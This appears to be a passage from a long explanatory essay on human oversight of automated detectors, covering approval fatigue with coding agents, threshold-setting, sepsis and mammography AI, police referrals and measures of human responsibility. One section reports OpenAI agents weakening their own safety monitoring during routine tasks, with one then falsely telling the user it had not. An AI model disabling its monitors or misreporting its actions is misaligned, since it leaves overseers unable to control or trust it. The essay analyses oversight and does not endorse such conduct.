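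People who had to approve each action in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers. Judging from the 140 rules, the third group had 35 people, who blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, so those who approved each action blocked about 60%. The automated review blocked about 54%. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to answer, and each described the action in ordinary language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so refusing one was not unusual. The studies measured different things, because an unrequested action isn't necessarily dangerous. But people who review a few understandable requests can apparently match an automated check at identifying actions they didn't ask for.

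### Do agents wear out the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies design agents damages people's ability to oversee them. Users have to complete a task and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can consider them. People respond by approving things without paying much attention, which is called approval fatigue and resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals. Over time, they also get less practice at the work and become worse at noticing mistakes in it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it can't handle.

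Mitchell and colleagues add that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work when training an agent, a tired user who approves everything teaches the agent to produce plans that are easy to approve. That signal could be quite misleading, since testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

Approval fatigue would produce a drop in the refusal rate like the one from 17% to 5% within a session, but fatigue during the session accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874, so most of the problem was present near the start. The testers may have arrived with habits from earlier work with agents, which would support the argument. Or the prompts may have been hard to understand and the stakes too low for testers to bother, which would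 call for different remedies.

People reject 39% of plans, so they still exercise judgement when reviewing them, which also limits the argument. This fits one remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is to save people's attention for decisions that need it. They would let the agent finish a meaningful piece of work before someone reviews it as a whole, and would define in advance what it may do without approval. They also suggest making people record their own view before they see the agent's, enforcing breaks, and ensuring that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. Users of a coding agent do not meet the last condition, because they want the task finished.

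Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it works. They are answering the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The settings data suggest that Claude Code's users adapted by removing the prompts.

No tester took part for longer than a session, so the data can't show whether the claim about skills is true. The claim matters more with auto mode, because a programmer who almost never sees a command may have forgotten how to judge one by the time three blocks trigger the fallback. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely, which hints that one form of attention replaces another. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did,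 so most would have no record to learn from later.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when those actions change important live systems, even though people caught so little in the experiment. With ask rules, a programmer can make the agent stop for approval only before such changes and leave the rest to the automated check. Someone who reads three commands a day, knowing that each could take a website offline, can give each one more attention than a tester at the fiftieth prompt.

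### Keeping the agent away from the settings

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing ordinary programming tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable.

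The error resembles the most common one Anthropic found in its check. In both, a model stretched an instruction to cover something the person had not agreed to. The error also suggests that a threshold counts as a control only if the system being monitored cannot change it, redirect the alerts or switch off the detector. If the system can do any of these, the threshold limits it only until it does, and the person who set the threshold may not know when that happens.

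Claude Code meets part of this condition by separating the model from the program around it. Anthropic explains that the program enforces permission rules, so instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the program lets it do. The auto mode check also ignores auto mode rules in a project's folder, because a project from the internet could otherwise set its own permissions. The default rules prohibit changing the agent's permission settings and disabling logs.

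The boundary is less clear when the agent helps to write the rules. Claude Code can draft the list of trusted places, and sometimes other rules, after scanning the project and the commands from recent sessions. It offers to draft the list if the check has blocked several actions and the user has not listed any trusted places. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole and can edit single entries afterwards. The user still decides, and may read a short list in plain English as attentively as people read plans. But the user may also approve it as quickly as people approve commands, and one careless approval would affect every later session.

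### When OpenAI calls the police

Companies also need escalation levels for how people use AI. Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

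OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had found the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers decided that the account broke the company's rules and banned it. They did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Unlike most users in auto mode, these reviewers judged the individual case, but a rule that others had written limited what they could do about it.

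OpenAI has since loosened the rule. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would refer it to the police.

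The threshold moved from evidence of planning to evidence of risk, which covers more people who will attack, but also many more who won't. O'Leary wrote that some of this work was done several months before her letter. A company that loosens such a rule can recheck closed cases against the new version, but her letter does not mention OpenAI doing so. She also wrote that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. The company promised to get better at detecting returning users and to reassess its detection thresholds periodically. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

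OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to charges, how many it made in earlier quarters, or how many conversations they came from. Suppose police investigated 200 people, two of whom would otherwise have carried out an attack. They would have investigated 99 other people for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if an investigation meant a conversation at the front door, but fewer would if it meant weeks in a cell.

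The harm a false alarm does depends partly on what OpenAI sends with the alert. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI's information reached the Brazilian authorities through the FBI, and they held the man for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child, but if the man wasn't dangerous, the replies might have helped to show it.

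Outsiders have struggled to check OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case. British Columbia sued the company in September, and the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to saying how many flagged users its reviewers decided not to refer, or what happened to those users.

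## How can a threshold-setter find out what is missed?

People notice false alarms when they read the alerts, but somebody usually has to go looking for misses. At the company whose AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, staff who set the threshold at 2.8 read about 270 alerts a day and find 21 harmful actions. The other 79 are among the about 99,730 actions that nobody looks at.

### Reading what the detector let through

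Staff could read a random sample of the unflagged actions. In a sample of 1,000, they will find 0.8 harmful ones on average, and about 45% of the time they will find none. Finding none is weak evidence that few are missed, because when a random sample of n cases contains no problems, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Here that is 3 in 1,000, or up to about 300 misses a day. If staff find exactly one, the plausible range is about 3 to 550 misses a day.

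Repeating the check helps. After reading 1,000 unflagged actions a day for 30 days, staff would have found about 24 misses and could conclude that the detector misses roughly 50 to 120 harmful actions a day. But they would have read almost four times as many unflagged actions as alerts. If they had time to read only 27 unflagged actions a day, they would find about one miss every seven weeks.

If a reviewer of unflagged actions mistakes one harmless action in 1,000 for a harmful one, most of the misses they report will be false, because so few unflagged actions are harmful. The reports are few enough for a second person to check them all.

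Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds far more misses for the same effort. About 2,050 actions a day score between 2 and 2.8, and 29 of them are harmful. Reading 1,000 of these would reveal 14 misses on average instead of 0.8. To estimate the total number of misses, staff then have to weight the ones they find. If they read a quarter of the actions in this band, each miss found there counts as four.

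However, the other 50 misses are among the nearly 98,000 actions that score below 2. Staff who read only actions that score near the threshold would learn nothing about these misses and would be unlikely to discover a new kind of harm that the detector scores like harmless actions. Some of the sample therefore has to come from the lowest-scoring actions, even though most checks there will find nothing.

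### Planting known cases

Another way to count misses is to create test cases with known answers. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it. The officer learns the result straight away. Under European Union rules, officers who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

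The company could plant harmful actions in its agents' logs in the same way. If it planted 100 and the detector flagged 21, the detector's true hit rate would probably be between 14% and 30%. A random sample would need tens of thousands of checks to give a comparable answer. With planted cases, the precision depends on how many the company plants, not on how rare real harm is. Planted cases can also test the people who answer alerts, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts.

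The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate how realistic 600 X-ray images with planted threats looked. Officers at the airport normally caught 88% of the planted threats. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

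Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats officers would catch. If officers caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The measure is still useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. Planting images also changes the detection rate being measured, because people miss more threats when threats are very rare, and the images are partly meant to make threats appear more often.

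For the company's detector, the error could be much larger. Real harmful actions score 2 on average. If engineers planted more blatant ones that averaged 3, the detector would flag 58% of them at the same threshold, and the company would believe its hit rate was almost three times the true rate. Engineers also can't plant kinds of harm they haven't thought of.

### Waiting for reports

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought of. For example, a user might complain that files have disappeared, and an engineer might trace the loss to an action that raised no alert. These reports are easy to collect and often concern the misses that did the most damage. But they can arrive too late, as with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, and they leave out any harm that the victim didn't notice or didn't connect with the agent.

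A rise in user reports can mean that the detector is missing more harms or just that users are reporting more of them. A threshold-setter can instead check what share of the reported harms the detector had flagged. If users report 50 harmful actions in a month and the detector had flagged 10 of them, its hit rate is about 20%, however many other harms went unreported. This works only while alerts don't stop the actions, because users don't report harms that were prevented. It also assumes that users are as likely to report the harms the detector missed as those it flagged. Blatant harms are probably easier for both users and the detector to notice, which would make the estimate too high.

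### The patients Epic's score missed

In 2018, Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a score for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the score on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the threshold at 6, it raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its d′ was only about 0.5.

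Staff at a hospital using the score could see that most alerts were false, but they could not see which cases it missed. If a doctor recognised sepsis without an alert, treatment went ahead and nothing marked the case as one the score had missed. The Michigan researchers found the misses by applying one definition of sepsis to the records of every stay, whether or not there had been an alert. Any hospital with electronic records could have done something similar, but hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

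Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the score would then have missed even more patients than the two-thirds it already missed. The two sides also counted different patients. One of the researchers objects, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

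Even when the score correctly flagged a patient, the alert sometimes added little because doctors had already given antibiotics. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) were flagged by the score and had not already received timely antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the score did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The score may have been relying on tests and drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. A threshold-setter who counts hits therefore also needs to check whether the alerts came before staff knew of the problem.

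In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems, and it did better than the original in all four. The areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. For each health system, they worked out which threshold would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | Share caught if those cases count as misses |
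|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The second column shows why a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan, where catching 60% takes a threshold of 14. The last column is calculated from the study's figures. The software can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues, following Epic's advice, left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Leaving them out is a fair way to judge the model, but they got no warning either, so a hospital estimating how many cases its alerts will miss needs to count them.

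Other misses do not appear in the table. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If neither the software nor the doctors recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient was counted as not having it, and the lack of an alert was counted as correct. An alert could also lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who didn't need them, turning a false alarm into an apparent hit. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small.

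A hospital can avoid the second problem by running a detector silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second version of Epic's model for 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 5,832 of these visits under the definition common in research, but in only 2,366 under the one American hospitals use to report their quality of care. The area under the ROC curve was 0.89 with the first definition, 0.94 with the second and 0.85 with a third, which public health officials use. The number of misses at any threshold therefore depends on which definition of sepsis is chosen.

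Tufts Medicine also ran the second version silently, at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, but without retraining it on its own patients. Besides counting hits and false alarms at that setting, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the effect of muting further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Muting lowered the area under the curve for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alert that counted as false, and muting then suppressed the later alert that would have been right. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. Both may be right, but a hospital that counts only alerts will not notice that muting has suppressed some correct ones.

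### Cancers between screenings

Swedish researchers designed a trial to count what an AI system's threshold missed. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10, and one read the rest, so every scan had at least one reader. Radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or above.

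In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to this procedure or to the usual two readers without AI. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% of scans scored 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Radiologists found only 6 cancers among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000.

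Those figures cover only the cancers that a radiologist found. To estimate the misses, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Before the trial began, they decided that the AI procedure would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than the usual one. They also planned an interim check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

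*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) report the results for all 105,915 women in the analysis. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

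| | AI decides how many read | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The procedure passed because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 20% more. The trial therefore rules out a large increase in interval cancers, with 44% fewer readings, but doesn't establish a reduction. Radiologists called back the same share of healthy women in both groups.

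The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of misses, because some tumours grow after the scan and no reader could have found them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31%. If the same share applied to MASAI, about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group would have been visible on the earlier scans.

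A slow-growing tumour can also go uncounted, because it may cause no symptoms for years. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. The usual readers therefore probably missed dozens that were still undetected two years later. If their group had as many cancers as the AI group, they found about 63% of them, not 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Lång said that studies of later screening rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

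### Why MASAI could measure its misses

Doctors eventually diagnose many missed breast cancers without knowing anything about the score. A woman notices a lump, a laboratory examines the tissue, and a cancer registry records the result. But in the sepsis studies, some of the evidence that a patient had been ill came from the same doctors who received the alerts. The AI company has even less evidence to check against, since no registry records the files its agents wrongly delete.

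MASAI also had a control group, without which nobody could have judged whether 82 interval cancers among 53,000 women was a good result. A hospital that changes a threshold for everyone at once can compare the outcome only with its own past, when its patients, staff and software may have been different. The MASAI researchers had also chosen the 20% limit beforehand, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. British police chiefs had no such test when they reversed the change to their face-matching threshold.

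The trial compared two whole procedures rather than two thresholds, so we can't tell from it whether sending scores of 9 to a second reader would have been better, or how much of the benefit came from the marks on suspicious areas. It also needed about 100,000 women, because fewer than 2 in 1,000 have an interval cancer.

An AI company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning each piece of its agents' work to one of two thresholds. If users eventually reported 5% of the misses, or about four a day across both groups, the company would need about seven months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in misses. By then it would probably have replaced the agents, the detector or both. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara throughout, and when its final results appeared in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year.

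### Checking again after an update

Counting alerts is the easiest way to notice that a detector's behaviour has changed, but a large increase in misses may barely change the count. Suppose a new version of the company's agents does harm in less obvious ways, so that the average harmful score falls from 2 to 1.5. At a threshold of 2.8, hits fall from 21 a day to 10. The number of alerts falls by only about 11 out of roughly 270, which is less than it normally varies from day to day.

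A reliable check needs cases whose outcome is known. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis model's accuracy every week for 24 weeks and detected no decline. They could do this because the hospitals had about 240 sepsis cases a week. The study ran from March to August and the model did not change during it, so it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy after an update or with winter infections.

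After an update, developers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. The MASAI researchers kept their scans for this purpose. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian scans. Two human readers had read each woman's scan, and the researchers knew which women had later developed an interval cancer.

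With the threshold still at 10, the new version would send about 5% more scans to a second reader. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score fell only from 90 to 89, but the scores of 24 had dropped below the threshold and those of 23 others had risen to it. A hospital that knew only the totals would conclude that the update had made no difference to interval cancers, although almost a quarter of them had crossed the threshold.

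The choice of stored cases also affects the test result. If Larsen and colleagues had kept only the cancers that radiologists found, the update would have looked like a clear improvement, and they would not have known that it did no better on the cancers radiologists had missed. Similarly, an AI company that tests each new detector on its past alerts can't tell whether the detector catches what earlier ones missed, unless it adds misses found through random checks and incident reports.

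## When do law and ethics count setting parameters as oversight?

Someone who counts a detector's misses and adjusts the threshold in response does much of what people expect of an overseer, but may never see any of the cases the threshold decides. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have proposed different tests of whether such a person has real control. The tests differ mainly on whether controlling how a system treats many cases is enough, or whether somebody must also be able to change the result in each one.

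### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
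- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to other people's interests while doing so.

People who set thresholds usually have causal power. Sterz and colleagues list adjusting parameters as one way of influencing a system, along with intervening while it runs and reversing its mistakes. At the company whose AI agents take 100 harmful actions a day, lowering the threshold from 2.8 to 1 catches 63 more of them. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, do not count, so the slider that only shuffled a social media feed would fail. Even a working threshold gives the person setting it no power over a kind of harm that the score does not register, unless that person also has the authority to replace the detector or hire reviewers.

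Epistemic access is harder to get. The Swedish mammography researchers had it because they followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. The British police chiefs who reversed their face-matching threshold had much less if they did not know how many of the lost matches had led to the right person. Nobody needs perfect knowledge, but someone who sets a threshold and sees only the alerts doesn't know how large the main risk is.

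Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions together to define moral responsibility. Under this definition, a manager who never checks for misses lacks epistemic access and so would not be responsible for reducing them, although most people would call the failure to check negligence. The definition can avoid this result if we apply it to the earlier decision not to check. The manager knew that detectors miss things, could have ordered a random sample, and chose not to, so the manager is responsible for not knowing about the misses and for at least some of what followed.

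A threshold-setter is often better placed to exercise self-control than a responder. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A committee that meets for an hour to choose an alarm limit doesn't have this problem and doesn't have to decide within seconds.

The intentions of the people who set thresholds are more of a worry, because many of them have conflicting roles. A hiring manager, for example, may have to guard against unfairness while inviting only the strongest candidates. Police chiefs want leads, and programmers who write permission rules for a coding agent want it to finish the task. These conflicts are a reason for someone with different interests to review the thresholds, though they don't make the thresholds wrong.

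Meeting the four conditions makes oversight effective, but Sterz and colleagues also limit what counts as oversight. They describe it as supervising a system, and say that engineering decisions and performance monitoring are separate tasks, even when the same person does them. On this view, an engineer who picks a default threshold before a product ships is not overseeing it, but a hospital committee that lowers the threshold after seeing patients come to harm probably is. Others count performance monitoring as part of oversight, as the distinction between layers of oversight shows.

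### Reasons and people behind the system

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). A system must "track" the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so its behaviour should change when those reasons, or the facts that matter to them, call for it. People must also be able to "trace" each outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

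Neither condition requires anyone to act while the system handles a particular case, so this account most readily counts setting thresholds as oversight. The view that one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms is the kind of reason the philosophers mean, and a well-chosen threshold makes the detector respond to it. If the problem then becomes ten times rarer and nobody moves the threshold, the system no longer tracks that reason properly.

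A threshold can also track one reason but not another. After Meta lowered its thresholds in October 2023, its filters responded to the danger of hostile posts but evidently not to the public value of the video from Al-Shifa Hospital. To respond to reasons that the score leaves out, the system needs a better score or a person who looks at the case.

Tracing can fail even when many people are involved, as it did with the Patriot batteries of 2003. On John Hawley's account, the engineers who designed the automatic mode and the commanders who chose to use it each had part of the necessary knowledge, and perhaps nobody had all of it. The same can happen when a vendor chooses a detector's threshold and a hospital chooses who answers the alerts. One person then needs to know both how the detector errs and what the staff can handle.

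### A score of zero

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to turn the question into a number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that remains once we know everything the machine contributed:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

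- Z is the outcome, for example whether an action is blocked.
- Y is the machine's part: what it measured, what it concluded and which action it selected.
- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain.
- H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that is left for someone who already knows Y.

The model has no other source of uncertainty, so it attributes any remaining uncertainty to the person. The result ranges from 0, when the machine fully determines the outcome, to 1, when the outcome does not depend on the machine.

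Suppose the company sets its threshold at 2 and lets the detector block every action it flags. The detector blocks about 2,320 of 100,000 actions, so before we see its output, the uncertainty about whether the next action will be blocked is about 0.16 bits. Once we know whether the detector flagged the action, no uncertainty is left, so human responsibility is 0 divided by 0.16, which is zero. It would also be zero at a threshold of 1 or 3, although a threshold of 1 catches 84 harmful actions and a threshold of 3 catches only 16.

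Now suppose a reviewer must confirm each alert before anything happens. If the reviewer blocks 45 of the 50 harmful actions the detector flagged and lets all the harmless ones through, the reviewer's share under the same formula is about 57%.

Once the threshold is in place, nobody affects what happens to a particular action, so the human contribution to the individual case is zero. A person whose post a filter deletes gains nothing from the care somebody took in choosing the cut-off. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, reach the same conclusion about single past events. If a car brakes by itself in an emergency, the driver contributes nothing to the braking.

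But the zero depends on counting the threshold as part of the machine. Douer and Meyer do this because engineers program the threshold into the software, though they accept that it can express the values of the designers or of the organisation that uses the system. We can instead count the threshold as a human contribution and calculate the threshold-setter's share before anyone has chosen a value. If thresholds of 1 and 2.8 are equally likely, the choice between them decides the outcome for the roughly 16% of actions that score between 1 and 2.8, and the score alone decides it for the rest. The formula then gives the threshold-setter a share of 39%.

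That figure is only rough, because it changes with the range of thresholds we think possible, but it does show that the person's share depends on when we measure it. A deeper limit is that the measure registers only variation, so it captures how much a person influences the outcome but not how well they judge. A committee that reviews its threshold every year and rightly keeps it would score zero on either calculation. A reviewer who ignored the detector and tossed a coin would score the maximum of 1.

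The model also assumes that the person, the machine and their surroundings stay statistically the same over time, so it leaves out one of the threshold-setter's most important tasks, noticing when something has changed. It doesn't account for how long decisions take either, so it can give the same score to an operator who must approve a missile launch and one who must veto it, even though that difference decided whether the system fired when a Patriot crew was distracted.

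So the zero means that threshold-setters can't serve as the human check on a single decision, but it doesn't prove that their role is empty. A better measure would compare the threshold they chose with the best one available, given what they knew at the time. Douer and Meyer propose a similar measure for people who act on a machine's advice. It scores how reasonable an action was given the information the person had, regardless of the outcome.

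### Does a larger human share help?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle whose length hinted at whether a product was defective, along with a red or green signal from a detector. The researchers varied how informative the length and the signal were. The table shows the share of responsibility an ideal inspector would have had and the share the students took.

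| Student's d′ | Detector's d′ | Ideal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The second row matters most for oversight because it describes people checking a machine that performs better than they do. These students took almost four times the share they should have, and this made the results worse. They reached a d′ of 2.0 with the detector, while the detector alone reached 2.3. They would have done better to follow the red and green signals and ignore the rectangle.

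The second experiment changed only the threshold. Thirty students with a d′ of 1 used two detectors that both had a d′ of 2.3. One flagged 87% of defective products and 13% of intact ones, which suited the students' payoffs. The other flagged 99.6% of defective products but also 65% of intact ones. The students' share was 43% with the first detector and 85% with the second. They noticed the difference, rating their contribution on a seven-point scale at an average of 2.3 with the first and 4.2 with the second.

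The combined d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.0, no better than the students could have done alone. Even an ideal inspector would have reached only 1.4 with the sensitive detector, so most of the loss came from the threshold. Setting a threshold this low leaves most of the decision to the people who answer the alerts and gives them less help with it. An organisation that wanted to show how much control its staff have could cite the 85%.

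In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software narrows a person's options. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Depending on the group, the software left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

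People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. Accuracy improved only in the group with one action. All participants could reject every action on offer, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone.

Faas and colleagues see a risk that designers will leave people a useless second option to keep them feeling responsible. The study did not test this, because its software removed the worst options first. But it suggests that feeling responsible is poor evidence of having control, because people with two options felt as responsible as people with six. The participants were not professionals and no real drone could crash, so operators who could lose their licence may feel differently.

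### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over the system. At least on Hawley's account, this describes the Patriot tactical director who was recommended for a reprimand after the Hornet's loss. The recommendation did not include the people who had left the batteries in automatic mode.

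A small study in an Israeli dairy, *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), shows how this can happen without ill will. A sensor signals when one of 30 milk containers is empty, so that the operator can start flushing it with detergent. There are about 144 alerts a day, and about once a month a sensor reports a full container as empty, so roughly one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a full container costs about 5,000 shekels, while climbing up to look inside an empty one costs about 750 in lost production.

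Even if the operator suspects that an alert is false, it is about 99.8% likely to be true. Flushing then costs 11 shekels on average and checking costs almost 750, so the best policy is always to flush. An operator who follows this policy adds nothing to the sensor's signal and has a responsibility score of zero. The researchers described to five employees an accident in which a worker followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the worker bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible.

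Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people provide only anecdotal evidence. They also cite their laboratory study as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves, but the published experiments found no such difference. The calculation leaves out the managers' valid point that the operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. But calling about all 144 alerts a day would be tiresome. A rule that flagged "empty" signals from recently filled containers as doubtful might have prevented the loss, and adding one is up to the people who set up the alerts.

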